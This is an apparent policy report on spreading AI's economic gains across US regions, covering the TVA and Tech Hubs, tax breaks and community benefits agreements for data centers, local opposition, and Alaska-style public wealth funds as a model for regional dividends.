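The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is probably the closest the United States has come to a growth center. Congress created it in 1933 to modernize 163 poor, mostly rural counties in and around Tennessee. It built dams, roads and a 650-mile canal. In the early 1950s, federal subsidies were worth about 10% of the average household's income. In 1959 Congress required the power system to pay for itself, and the subsidies soon became negligible.

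Congress also considered similar authorities for other regions but never approved them. Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, compared the TVA counties with 828 counties that six of these authorities would have covered, with the rest of the South, and with the rest of the country. They gave more weight to counties that had resembled the TVA's before the program.

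Between 1940 and 1960, farm and factory employment both grew about 10 to 12 percentage points faster per decade in the TVA region. After the subsidies ended, the farm gains disappeared, but factory employment kept growing faster than elsewhere. From 1940 to 2000, it grew 5.9% more per decade than in similar counties nationwide, which compounds to about 40% more factory jobs. Factory wages barely changed, but family incomes appear to have risen as people left farms for better-paid factory work.

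Growth that outlasts its subsidy is what supporters of growth centers hope for. But Kline and Moretti found that the gains from clustering in the valley were fully offset by losses elsewhere. To see how, suppose a city has 1,000 workers and a town has 100, all producing $100,000 a year, and the elasticity of productivity with respect to size is 0.06 in both. One worker moves from the city to the town:

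- **The town grows by 1%.** Its productivity rises by 0.06%, which is worth $6,000 on output of $10 million.
- **The city shrinks by 0.1%.** Its productivity falls by 0.006%, which costs $6,000 on output of $100 million.

Moving workers raises national output only if productivity responds more strongly to the density of workers in the place that receives them than in the place they leave. Kline and Moretti found no sign of such a difference in manufacturing, which weakens the case for critical mass.

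The TVA still paid off, with estimated benefits of $23.8 billion and costs of $17.3 billion. All of the net gain came from the dams, roads and other infrastructure, which made factories more productive. Kline and Moretti caution that the result probably depends on conditions in the 1930s. AI computing is a less durable investment than a dam, because chips become outdated within years.

Top-down attempts to recreate Silicon Valley have mostly failed, according to Kerr and Robert-Nicoud, although governments helped many clusters grow. They advise local officials to help industries that have already taken root. Atkinson and colleagues point to the Research Triangle as a place where federal support mattered. In Kerr and Robert-Nicoud's data for 2015 to 2018, the Raleigh-Durham area had 0.5% of the US population, 1.4% of patents and 0.5% of venture capital. Decades of effort had built a strong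 research economy there but had not made it a center of startup finance.

### Tech Hubs and other regional programs

The growth centers plan helped inspire the federal Tech Hubs program, according to *How to prevent a winner-take-most outcome for the U.S. AI economy* (Muro and Liu, 2021). Congress created the program in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and authorized $10 billion for it, but has provided only a small part of that. The Economic Development Administration (EDA), part of the Commerce Department, chose 31 hubs. It awarded $504 million to 12 of them in July 2024 and gave $500,000 to each of the other 19, according to EDA's *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs (Tech Hubs)*.

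In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, EDA selected six more hubs for awards of $22 million to $48 million each, according to the Commerce Department. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, withdrew the awards that year, calling the process "rushed, opaque, and unfair" in a Commerce Department statement. After a new competition, EDA announced $169 million for six hubs in July 2026. Only Maine and Missouri won in both rounds, according to the news site FedScoop.

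The two rounds total $673 million for 18 hubs, or about $37 million each. The growth centers plan called for about $10 billion per center, roughly 270 times as much.

Few of the new awards are for AI. The trade group SSTI lists $38 million for processing critical minerals in Missouri, $30 million for quantum technology around Illinois and $16 million for AI-assisted drug manufacturing in Virginia. Maine's $20 million is for [products made from its forests](Ripon Advance's *Maine’s Tech Hub nabs $20M federal award with Collins’ support* (2026)).

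These awards are part of a wider federal effort that has put $2.75 billion into regional technology coalitions over the past five years, according to *The US government is running the biggest pro-entrepreneurship experiment in American history* (Wink, 2026). Seattle-area startups raised more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. An early program, the Build Back Better Regional Challenge, funded 21 coalitions, including one in Georgia that received more than $65 million to bring AI into manufacturing. Eleven of the 21 built standing organizations, and four won further federal awards. A standing organization is a modest result, since a region can have one without gaining any AI companies.

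The Tech Hubs program is up for reauthorization with a thin political base. Fewer than ten of the 41 Republicans who voted for the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act will sit in the next Congress (Wink 2026, *The CHIPS and Science coalition is mostly gone. Its programs are not*). The TVA, by contrast, had two decades of heavy funding.

### Chip plants in Arizona

The same law set aside $39 billion for chip plants, where the sums come much closer to those in the growth centers plan. In November 2024 the Commerce Department completed a $6.6 billion award to TSMC, which had promised to invest more than $65 billion in three Phoenix plants. TSMC expected the plants to create about 6,000 permanent jobs, so the subsidy comes to about $1.1 million per job. In March 2025 the company raised its planned investment to $165 billion. Its first Phoenix plant was already making chips, and that October Nvidia showed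 the first wafer of its Blackwell AI chips made there.

The subsidy does not account for all of this. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, two years before the law passed, although it was counting on some government support. Intel had also been making chips in Chandler, near Phoenix, since 1980. That fits Kerr and Robert-Nicoud's advice to build on existing industries, and the large-plant study's finding that gains depend on nearby firms that can share workers.

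Arizona has gained factories that make AI hardware, while Nvidia still designs its chips in California. In July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent for $874 million in chip research incentives for GlobalFoundries, Kepler and other companies (Jamison, 2026, *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives*).

### Public computing for research

University researchers outside the hubs often lack the computing power they need for AI research. A federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computers and data, at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic raised 25 times that amount in one funding round in spring 2026.

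By mid-2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded 19 AI research institutes at universities across the country, each with $4 million to $5 million a year. In August 2026, the NSF launched a $100 million program for ten state and regional AI computing hubs (Bennet 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). That averages $10 million per hub, enough for about 330 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, with nothing left for buildings, power or staff.

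| Program | Money | Recipients | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth centers plan (proposed) | About $100 billion | 10 metro areas | $10 billion |
| Tech Hubs, 2024 and 2026 awards | $673 million | 18 hubs | $37 million |
| NSF's AI institutes, to mid-2023 | Nearly $500 million | 19 institutes | $26 million |
| NSF's AI computing hubs, 2026 | $100 million | 10 hubs | $10 million |

Some states spend more, such as New York, which launched Empire AI in 2024 with over $400 million in public and private money. Its computers are at the University at Buffalo, and researchers at Columbia, Cornell and other universities use them over the network. Many of these researchers live in New York City. California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

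Shared computing may help a university keep professors who would otherwise leave for a company with more chips, but it does less to keep their students, who can move to San Francisco after their training.

### Whether spreading AI out costs the country output

Muro and colleagues acknowledge that some economists think geographic concentration is best for innovation. Moretti's disputed estimate that spreading inventors evenly would reduce US patents by about 11% supports this view. Wiebe's elasticities, 0.143 for the largest clusters and 0.019 for the smallest, strengthen their case. If those figures were causal and applied to the earlier example, moving one worker from the city to the town would lose the city $14,300 and gain the town only $1,900.

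But the candidates for growth centers fall between those extremes, and the plan would work best if the elasticity were highest in medium-sized clusters. Atkinson and colleagues also argue that high costs in the hubs already push companies to expand in places such as Bangalore and Vancouver. A new center in Indianapolis that attracted this work would take little from San Francisco.

Supporters also argue that jobs created in struggling areas are more likely to employ people who would otherwise be out of work. Suppose a new $100,000 job has a 25% chance of going to such a person if it is created in a struggling metro area, and a 10% chance if it is created in San Francisco. The country gains $25,000 in expected output from the first job and $10,000 from the second. That $15,000 difference would slightly outweigh the $12,400 net loss in the example above.

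This argument is weaker for AI research than for most work, because experienced AI researchers are rarely unemployed. Technicians and construction workers are more likely to come from the local unemployed. The argument is also weaker for growth centers than for the poorest places, since the plan chooses metro areas that are already doing fairly well.

Muro and colleagues cite Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley, who found social returns above 20% on federal research spending during the Space Race. This finding supports public research spending in general. To show that the money should go to new places, economists would have to compare returns there with returns on the same amount spent at Stanford or Berkeley.

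Payroll records could help settle the dispute by showing whether people hired in a new center had been out of work or had moved from a hub. Economists also need estimates of the elasticity for mid-sized clusters that avoid the errors Wiebe found. After the first regional coalition grants end in spring 2027, economists will be able to see whether any of the coalitions keep growing without federal money, as the TVA region's factories did.

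Economists could compare the Tech Hubs that kept their funding with the four that won awards in January 2025, lost them and did not win again. But $37 million over five years pays for about 50 people at $150,000 each. An effect of that size would be almost impossible to detect in a metro area with half a million workers, so the comparison could show no effect even if much larger grants would work.

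## Host agreements, tax breaks and what data centers pay locally

Developers are working on nearly 3,000 data centers across the United States, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). A finished data center adds few permanent jobs, so tax revenue is often the host county's largest lasting gain. The amount depends on what the county can tax and how much of that revenue is given up to win the project.

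### What a county can tax

Counties tax land and buildings, which usually hold their value for decades. Many also tax business personal property, which includes servers. The servers in a data center can cost more than the building, but they lose value quickly. Suppose a company installs $1 billion of servers, and the county values them at 50% of their cost in the first year, 40% in the second, and so on down to 10% in the fifth. A 2% tax would raise $10 million in the first year, $2 million in the fifth and $30 million in all.

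A tax abatement is a reduction or waiver of taxes that a government grants to attract investment. A ten-year abatement would cover the entire taxable life of these servers, so the county would never collect any tax on them.

States and many counties also tax sales. A 6% sales tax on the same servers would raise $60 million at purchase, most of which would usually go to the state. The company would owe the tax again each time it replaced its servers. The City of De Soto, Kansas, expects upgrades every two to three years, according to its *Data Center Campus Project*.

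Many cities also raise revenue from electricity through a franchise fee, a percentage of what customers in the city pay for power. A data center's power bill is so large that even a small percentage of it can exceed everything a small town collects in property tax.

Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, has one of the largest data center tax bases in the country. It has more than 25 million square feet of operating data centers and another 4 million under construction, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments. Few counties can copy Loudoun, whose fiber network developed around the internet company AOL in the late 1990s.

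Smaller places have gained too. Quincy, Washington, used data center taxes to help lower residents' property taxes, replace a hospital and upgrade its high school, according to *No Free Ride*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Schmidt 2026). Officials in Joliet, Illinois, expect a proposed campus to bring in about $310 million in property taxes and $40 million in utility taxes over 30 years, or nearly $12 million a year.

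### What governments give up

State sales tax exemptions are usually the most expensive tax breaks, and their cost rises as companies buy more equipment. Virginia's exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bahar and Wright. Tech Policy Press' *Community Benefits from a Hyperscale Data Center Are a Mighty Tall Order* puts the current annual loss at $2.5 billion in Georgia, $1.9 billion in Virginia and $1 billion in Texas.

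Georgia's school districts will lose roughly $300 million this year because of the exemption, according to an analysis by Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that monitors business subsidies. The estimated losses include $35.5 million in Gwinnett County, the state's largest district (Jacobson, 2026, *Georgia’s building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools*). Data centers are also exempt from local sales taxes, including those that pay for school construction, and Good Jobs First estimates that this could cost up to $645 million this fiscal year.

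These sums overstate the loss if some data centers came only because of the tax break. University of Georgia research cited in the analysis found that about 70% of the state's data center construction would have happened anyway. By that estimate, schools could have collected about $210 million of the $300 million without the tax break. Data centers can also raise school revenue through property taxes, and a spokesperson for the Cobb County district told Jacobson that its schools had seen no effect.

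A county that offers no tax break of its own still loses its share of the sales tax when the state grants an exemption. Many local governments add abatements anyway. Liberty, Missouri, approved $200 million in tax breaks for a project with 30 jobs at an average salary of about $95,000, according to KCUR's *Liberty welcomes AI data center with $200 million in tax breaks* (2026). The tax breaks equal about 70 years of payroll for those jobs.

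Abatements often take the form of bonds, so the amounts can look alarming. In Missouri, the city issues bonds, takes legal ownership of the equipment and leases it back to the developer, so nobody owes property tax on it. Warrenton, which had 8,429 residents in 2020, will issue $85 billion of these bonds, or roughly $10 million per resident according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Warrenton residents are unlikely to have to repay the bonds. De Soto, which authorized up to $50 billion in similar bonds, explains that the city has no duty to repay them and that the figure caps how much private spending can qualify for tax breaks. Warrenton will, however, lose tax revenue. For 15 to 20 years, the developer will make payments in lieu of taxes, giving most local taxing bodies only 25% of what it would otherwise owe them on the equipment.

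Tax breaks may have very little influence on where large cloud companies build. Bahar and Wright found that incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, such as Google's and Amazon's. On a $1 billion campus, that is about $20 million. A company would probably give up that much to get power a year sooner.

In counties with colocation data centers, which rent out space, incentives equal about 62% of construction investment. Subsidies may well decide where these facilities go. But Bahar and Wright point out that these data centers bring the smallest gains in employment, even though they receive the largest subsidies relative to investment.

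The 2% is an average for state incentives, and local deals can be much larger. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, agreed to return 70% of a data center's property taxes for 20 years, an estimated $529 million. One local official told the Federation of American Scientists that incentives are necessary, but warned against giving away so much that a community loses its main reason for wanting a data center.

### Bargaining over a site

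Power, land and fiber make a site valuable, but its county has less bargaining power if a neighboring county offers much the same. Suppose a developer would pay up to $200 million in local taxes to build in a region rather than go elsewhere. If only one county there has a suitable site, it could collect close to $200 million. If two counties have one, and hosting costs each of them $20 million in roads and services, competition could push the tax down to little more than $20 million, because each county gains by undercutting the other at any price above its costs.

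Power and fiber may determine which region gets a data center, while taxes help determine which town in the region gets it. This helps explain why developers press hard for tax breaks that seem too small to matter. Beale Infrastructure, which is building in De Soto, withdrew from Gardner, another Kansas City suburb, after that city refused it incentives, according to KSHB.

A state can stop this bidding more easily than a county can. Virginia has enacted a tax on data centers' electricity use, which no county can waive to win a project. Schmidt says the tax should raise $600 million a year. That would be a little over a third of what the state's sales tax exemption cost in fiscal 2025. Pennsylvania offers faster permits to developers who meet standards that include creating at least 50 permanent jobs and paying at least 125% of the statewide wage.

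A county's bargaining power depends as much on timing as on competition. A developer may need rezoning, a water connection or a vote on a tax abatement, and the county can withhold each until it gets acceptable terms. Once it has approved them all, it has little left to offer. AI for Lifelong Learners' *Community negotiation guide* therefore advises communities to negotiate before any approval.

The computing company Nebius already owned its site in Independence, Missouri, and the city had approved industrial zoning in 2022. The tax break was therefore one of the few things the city could still withhold, and opponents hoped that refusing it would send the company elsewhere. City officials estimated that Nebius would pay $35 million to $55 million a year in lieu of taxes, according to KCUR (2026).

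De Soto also had less bargaining power from the start because the land already had suitable zoning. The city didn't have to notify residents or hold a zoning hearing. It kept some control by requiring a public hearing and a council vote on incentives for each phase.

The city approved incentives for a Beale campus of about 1.14 million square feet, but the design has since grown to 2.9 million. A resident called the larger design a "breach of understanding," according to the Johnson County Post's *De Soto’s approved data center project doubles in size from initial designs* (2026).

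Agreements can also restrict what the government does later. In DeKalb, Illinois, ordinances passed after the project's approval don't apply to the developer unless it accepts them. Frederick County, Maryland, would breach its agreement if it adopted zoning rules that undermined the developer's ability to build. Many agreements last 10 to 20 years, so a county can commit to terms before anyone knows what the site will be worth. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments refuse any tax break they can't renegotiate after five years.

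Secrecy further weakens local governments. Developers and officials often negotiate under nondisclosure agreements, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*. A county that can't see the terms other counties got has trouble judging its own offer. In Effingham County, Georgia, the public learned of an OpenAI data center less than 36 hours before the first open house about it.

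### Community benefits agreements

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises payments or services to the community that accepts its project. In return, the developer usually gets local support or less opposition, and the community may write to state regulators in support of the developer, according to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026). If a city signs the agreement, its demands must not be so burdensome that a court could treat them as taking the developer's property without compensation. A local group can sign instead of the city.

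In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a comparison of ten such agreements, most of which it obtained through public records requests. Only the one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is titled "community benefits agreement." The others are mostly development contracts with similar promises. Parts of the St. Louis agreement may still be under negotiation.

Eight of the ten agreements include financial contributions, but some are much more secure than others. Lancaster's developers will pay $20 million, half to a community foundation and half to a clean energy fund, and a bank letter of credit guarantees the money. In Pima County, Arizona, the payments are only projected, and the developer can choose not to make them. Festus, Missouri, will get $40 million over ten years and $5 million for a fire station, but only if the developer gets its tax abatement.

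The Federation of American Scientists suggests that these payments should at least equal the developer's total savings from a tax abatement. If an abatement saves a developer $90 a year for ten years, the developer should pay the community at least $900. Cedar Rapids will get far less than this minimum, since it will receive $18 million for its community fund and return an estimated $529 million in taxes.

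**Water.** Six agreements deal with water, which data centers use mainly for cooling. Lancaster's limits use to 20,000 gallons a day and requires a closed-loop system, which recycles the same water. Pima County's requires air cooling. In Frederick County, the developer will pay for a reclaimed water system, and the developer's maximum use of drinking water will fall from 1.5 million to 0.3 million gallons a day once the system is ready. Festus left most details to a later plan. Measurable limits matter because municipal systems supply 97% of data centers' water, according to the Water Foundation, and residents can end up paying for upgrades.

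Six agreements also cover energy, but mostly its source rather than its effect on household bills. St. Louis requires half of the data center's power to be renewable within five years of opening. Festus protects other customers most clearly, by requiring the developer to pay for any new energy infrastructure. The DeKalb and El Paso agreements don't cap consumption.

Cities and counties usually don't set electricity rates, so state regulators have to do much of this work. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines for a data center that reserves 300 megawatts but uses only 100. If the company pays in proportion to its use, other customers could have to cover the remaining $200 million. Schmidt recommends that large customers pay for the capacity they reserve and pay penalties if they abandon a project.

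**Hiring.** The Federation of American Scientists' descriptions of the agreements suggest that some have binding employment requirements, although it concludes that none do. El Paso can cut the developer's tax grants if the project has fewer than 50 full-time employees. In Warrenton, the developer owes extra payments if it doesn't create 70 jobs with average pay of at least $100,000. St. Louis also has penalties for hiring too few people. None of the agreements seems to set a binding target for local hiring. Lancaster's agreement leaves the local share of the workforce to a later plan, and Pima County has only a letter about giving priority to local labor.

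Few of the agreements say much about what happens when a data center closes. St. Louis requires a plan if the site stands empty for more than a year. In Marysville, Ohio, the developer would have to repay up to three years of waived taxes if it stopped operating for more than a year, and a claim on the property secures the repayment. Nobody knows how well such clauses work. Several people the Federation of American Scientists interviewed had never heard of a data center that had closed. One advised governments to approve a closure plan when they approve the data center.

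**Enforcement.** Nine agreements set out remedies for broken promises, some of them weak. In Pima County, neither side can ask a court to force the other to perform, and disputes about the renewable energy promise go to a meeting and then to nonbinding mediation. In Marysville, the developer can transfer its obligations to a buyer and free itself from liability by giving notice. Frederick County must approve any transfer, and the developer's obligations pass to later owners.

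Residents need information to enforce these terms. Lancaster's developers have to publish a website and report energy use every year, and St. Louis requires annual reports on electricity, water and noise. In DeKalb, the company can review public records requests and redact information. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* argues that the contracts should be public.

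The AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* is more skeptical of the approach. An agreement covers one project, so the next developer owes nothing under it. A few residents may also make concessions without everyone else's consent, which can divide local opposition. The institute prefers legislation. Officials who have used these agreements told the Federation of American Scientists that an agreement can supplement a zoning ordinance but can't replace one.

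### Four places compared

Tuscaloosa County, Alabama, has one of the largest deals. The developer Applied Digital will build a $3.2 billion data center in Brookwood and pay $13.5 million a year for 20 years, or $270 million in total, according to *Tuscaloosa County lands $3.2 billion data center* (Everett, 2026). The annual payment is about 0.4% of the initial investment. If Applied Digital finances the full $3.2 billion at 8%, interest would cost $256 million a year, 19 times the annual payment.

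The county's economic development authority waived an estimated $314.5 million in taxes over the same period, so the project will pay about 86 cents for each dollar waived. It will still owe full school taxes, about $131.5 million. The payments and remaining taxes should bring in more than $440 million over 20 years, compared with about $485 million from full taxes without the payments.

The deal is therefore good if there was more than about a 9% chance that Applied Digital would have gone elsewhere without the abatement. This assumes that all the waived taxes were local. If some were the state's, local governments gave up less. However, the payments are fixed, so inflation will reduce their value. At 2.5% inflation, $13.5 million in 20 years will buy what about $8.2 million buys today. The agreement covers only the first 160 acres, and any expansion on the developer's other land would need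 a new one.

The developer in Frederick County, Maryland, offered more than $110 million, including $30 million for an elementary school. Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package* describes the offer as a record, though the Tuscaloosa total, announced the same month, is larger. The Maryland deal includes no tax abatement, so the money adds to the taxes the county collects. The developer also promised to support a new state tax on data center equipment, and the county can move money among the listed projects without asking permission. In return, the developer gets a freeze on zoning rules during construction.

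The difference is clearer when the promised payments stand next to the taxes waived:

| Place | Promised payments | Estimated taxes waived | Paid for each dollar waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | $529 million | 3 cents |
| Tuscaloosa County, Alabama | $270 million | $314.5 million | 86 cents |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | None in the agreement | Nothing waived |
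| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | None in the agreement | Nothing waived |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | None | Nothing waived |

De Soto expects most of its revenue from the campus to come from franchise fees on electricity. Under the 2025 terms, Beale would pay 40.5 cents per square foot each year instead of property tax, for up to ten years per building. The campus as first planned would pay about $462,000 a year, divided among the city, county, schools and other bodies. The city expects about $1.5 million a year in franchise fees from each of the four buildings, but capped the total at $5.5 million in the first year. KCUR's *De Soto mayor welcomes data center growth* (2026) reports a forecast of more than $5 million a year.

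The city lowered its franchise fee from 5% to 3.75% for this campus. At the standard rate and without the cap, the same power use would bring in about $8 million a year, so the city gives up roughly $2.5 million, about as much as its total property tax revenue in 2025. Even the reduced fee would bring in more than twice that amount, which explains the mayor's enthusiasm. The larger campus would increase the payments based on square footage, but not the franchise fees once they reached the cap, which rises only 1.5% a year.

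Beale also announced a $250,000 fund for nonprofits, less than 0.01% of the cost of its $3 billion project, according to KCADC's *Beale Infrastructure Announces $250,000 in Community Investments for De Soto, Kansas* (2026). Digital Realty, which wants to build a second data center in De Soto, offered residents $1,000 a year for ten years as credits on utility bills and property taxes, according to CBS News' *Data center developer offers residents of Kansas town $1,000 each* (2026). The credits would be up to $1,000 per household, and some neighbors were doubtful, according to Ledonne's *De Soto data center plans to offer $1,000 to households* (2026). If the town of 7,000 has 2,500 households, the credits would cost about $2.5 million a year.

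Effingham County's local agencies promised homeowners property tax relief from part of what OpenAI will pay, but had not explained what they would do with the rest (Lee, 2026, *Effingham promises homeowner tax breaks from part of OpenAI windfall*). Tenants benefit from property tax relief only if landlords lower their rents, whereas a credit on the electricity bill can reach them directly.

### Moratoriums and public opposition

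Developers have raised their offers because they are meeting much more resistance. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their communities. Local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 projects worth $41 billion in the first quarter of the year, according to the Water Foundation. The New Lede's *The Kansas community fighting data centers before they arrive* cites a count of at least 430 local Facebook groups against data centers, with more than 525,000 members.

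More than 100 communities have enacted moratoriums (temporary bans) on new data centers, according to Bahar and Wright. The Federation of American Scientists examined 42 local measures, of which 33 date from 2026. Fourteen are moratoriums, including those in Denver, Minneapolis and Seattle. Officials usually explain that their zoning code doesn't mention data centers and that they need time to write rules.

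Voters have also acted directly. In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers, the first that an American city has adopted by ballot. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% voted to require a public vote before the city offers tax incentives to a data center developer. But Maryland's Supreme Court blocked a referendum in Frederick County on a 2,614-acre zone for data centers.

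Schmidt argues that blanket moratoriums on data centers only send investment elsewhere. Jay, Maine, a town of about 4,600, lost a fifth of its tax base when its largest paper mill closed. It then secured a $550 million data center that should bring more than 100 permanent jobs. Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium partly to protect that project.

The argument is strongest against a moratorium in a single town, because a developer can go to the next town. A statewide moratorium at least keeps neighboring counties from underbidding one another while the state writes common rules. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium in July 2026, and President Trump criticized it. A statewide moratorium may also leave towns like Jay waiting a year or more for revenue they need now.

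### Whether payments to residents are bribes

Companies have offered gifts and cash to communities where they are building or hope to build data centers. According to Hoplamazian's *Want an Animal Shelter?* (2026), Meta gave teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, $50,000 bonuses, and OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million for a recreation center in Saline, Michigan, near a $43 billion data center. The developer NorthPoint offered $10,000 to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, if it could build a data center for Amazon there. Some residents called the offer a bribe.

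Meta has also announced a $1 billion fund for communities affected by its AI projects. CRE Daily's *Meta Launches $1B Fund Amid AI Data Center Pushback* compares it with the $145 billion that Meta expects to invest in 2026. The fund is about 0.7% of that amount.

In October 2026, Trump urged data center companies to "MAKE DEALS" with host towns and pay a dividend to the community, its residents or both (The News International, *Trump calls for data center dividend for local communities*, 2026). He did not name an amount, a source of funding, a timetable or rules for who would qualify (EconoTimes, *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities*, 2026). He also said large new data centers must generate their own electricity (Political Wire, *Trump Says Data Centers Must Provide Own Electricity*, 2026).

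Money alone may not change many minds. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that even multimillion-dollar donations don't seem to be moving public opinion.

A bribe is usually a secret payment to someone who has a duty to decide impartially. A public offer to every household is different because residents are free to vote in their own interest. People near a data center live with the noise, years of construction and perhaps higher electricity bills, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. If developers pay no compensation, they have no financial reason to take these burdens into account. Gifts to public bodies are harder to defend if the same bodies inspect the site or advise on its permits.

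Paying every household the same amount can be unfair. Suppose a data center would cost 950 households in a township $2,000 each and the 50 households closest to it $50,000 each. If the developer offers every household $10,000, it pays $10 million, more than twice the total loss of $4.4 million. The 950 households each come out $8,000 ahead and have good reason to vote yes, but the 50 closest are each still $40,000 worse off.

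The developer could compensate every household in full for less than half the money, but then 950 of them would only break even and might not vote for the project. Payments matched to the harm are compensation in the ordinary sense, while an equal payment designed to win a majority is closer to what the critics in Hazle Township had in mind. The Festus agreement takes the first approach for the project's closest neighbors by offering certain homeowners within 1,000 feet a voluntary buyout.

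Compensation also shouldn't come out of money residents were already owed. If a county waives $2,000 per household in taxes and the developer gives each household $1,000, residents are worse off than if the county had collected the tax and cut their bills. Annual credits can run out while the data center is still operating, as Digital Realty's would if its site lasted more than ten years. A county that collected the tax could spend some of it now and invest the rest for later residents.

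## Regional wealth funds and public equity stakes in AI

Alaska has invested part of its oil income for future residents since 1977, and people who want AI profits to reach places without AI firms often treat it as a model. Its Permanent Fund is a public wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund whose returns pay for services or dividends. More than 60 countries have at least one such national fund, according to The Fulcrum. Norway's is the largest, with $2.1 trillion, and now contributes more to the national budget than the country's oil profits do.

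### How Alaska's fund works

The Alaska Permanent Fund's original money comes from royalties that companies pay to extract the state's oil, gas and minerals. A 1976 constitutional amendment requires Alaska to put at least 25% of its royalties and related mineral income into the fund. The first deposit was $734,000. By June 30, 2026, the fund held $91.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). That is about $124,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents.

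The fund now earns far more from its investments than from oil. In the year to June 2026, royalties added $535 million, while realized income (interest, dividends, rents and profits on asset sales) came to $8.2 billion.

The Alaska Permanent Fund began with US Treasury bonds and now owns assets around the world. Its managers aim to hold 32% in listed shares, 20% in bonds, 18% in private companies, 11% in real estate and the rest in other investments, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). Over 42 years it has returned an average of 8.8% a year.

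A state corporation chooses the investments, but the legislature decides how much to spend. The corporation keeps the fund in two accounts. The constitution bars legislators from spending the principal, which was worth $73.8 billion in June 2026. They can spend the earnings reserve, which held the other $18.1 billion, through the ordinary budget.

State law limits the yearly draw to 5% of the fund's average value over five fiscal years, leaving out the most recent one. For the budget year that began in July 2026, the average was $79.9 billion, so the draw is $4.0 billion. The fund has since grown, so this is about 4.3% of its current value. The managers aim to earn 5 percentage points more than inflation. If they succeed, the state can draw 5% a year indefinitely without reducing what the fund can buy.

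The draw covers about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, which legislators can spend as they choose, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Some of it pays an equal dividend to every eligible resident. The 2026 dividend was $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Sabbatini's *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (2026) reports that more than 600,000 people were due to receive it. The basic payment of $1,000 was the same as in 2025, when it was the lowest, adjusted for inflation, since dividends began in 1982.

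The basic payment cost $674.1 million, or about a sixth of the year's draw, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division. An older formula would have paid about $3,800 each in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Paying that to 600,000 people would have cost $2.3 billion, or 60% of that year's draw, and left much less for state services. The formula is still in state law, but legislators have set the amount each year since a 2017 Alaska Supreme Court ruling and later legislative action.

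Legislators also decide whether to move enough earnings into the principal to offset inflation. In fiscal year 2026 they moved nothing, although the corporation estimated that offsetting inflation would have taken about $1.5 billion. That money is still in the fund, but in the account legislators can spend from.

### How much a region would have to save

The amount a fund needs to pay a dividend depends on three numbers:

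size of fund = yearly payment per person × number of people ÷ payout rate

Paying $1,000 a year to 500,000 people costs $500 million. A regional fund that pays out 4% of its value each year would need $12.5 billion to cover this, or $25,000 per person. That is more than 18 times what the federal Tech Hubs program has awarded to all its hubs combined.

Host payments from data centers are much smaller. The developer in Tuscaloosa County, Alabama, agreed to pay $13.5 million a year for 20 years. If the county saved every payment and earned 5% a year, it would end up with about $446 million:

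13.5 × (1.05^20 − 1) ÷ 0.05 = 446

A 4% payout would then be about $18 million a year, or $78 for each of the county's roughly 230,000 residents. The result depends on the return:

| Yearly return | Fund after 20 years | Yearly payout at 4% | Payout per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $363 million | $14.5 million | $63 |
| 5% | $446 million | $17.9 million | $78 |
| 7% | $553 million | $22.1 million | $96 |

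The fund would start paying as the developer's payments stopped, and at a 5% return it would pay more than the developer had. But each resident would have given up $59 a year for 20 years. If inflation averaged 2.5%, the $78 payout would buy what $47 buys today. It would also keep losing value, because a fund that earns 5% and pays out 4% grows by only 1% a year. To keep up with 2.5% inflation, the fund would have to earn about 6.5% or cut its payout to about 2.5%.

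The same payments would provide much more per person in a small place. A county of 7,000 people could pay each resident about $2,550 a year from the $446 million fund. Alaska also benefits from having few people and a lot of oil. It deposited about $720 in royalties per resident in the 2026 fiscal year, 12 times what Tuscaloosa County's payments would provide.

A state could save on a larger scale. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025. If the state collected that amount every year and invested it at 5%, it would have about $53 billion after 20 years. A 4% annual payout would be $2.1 billion, or about $240 for each of the state's roughly 8.8 million residents. This estimate is optimistic because some companies would build elsewhere if they had to pay the tax.

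### Regional designs

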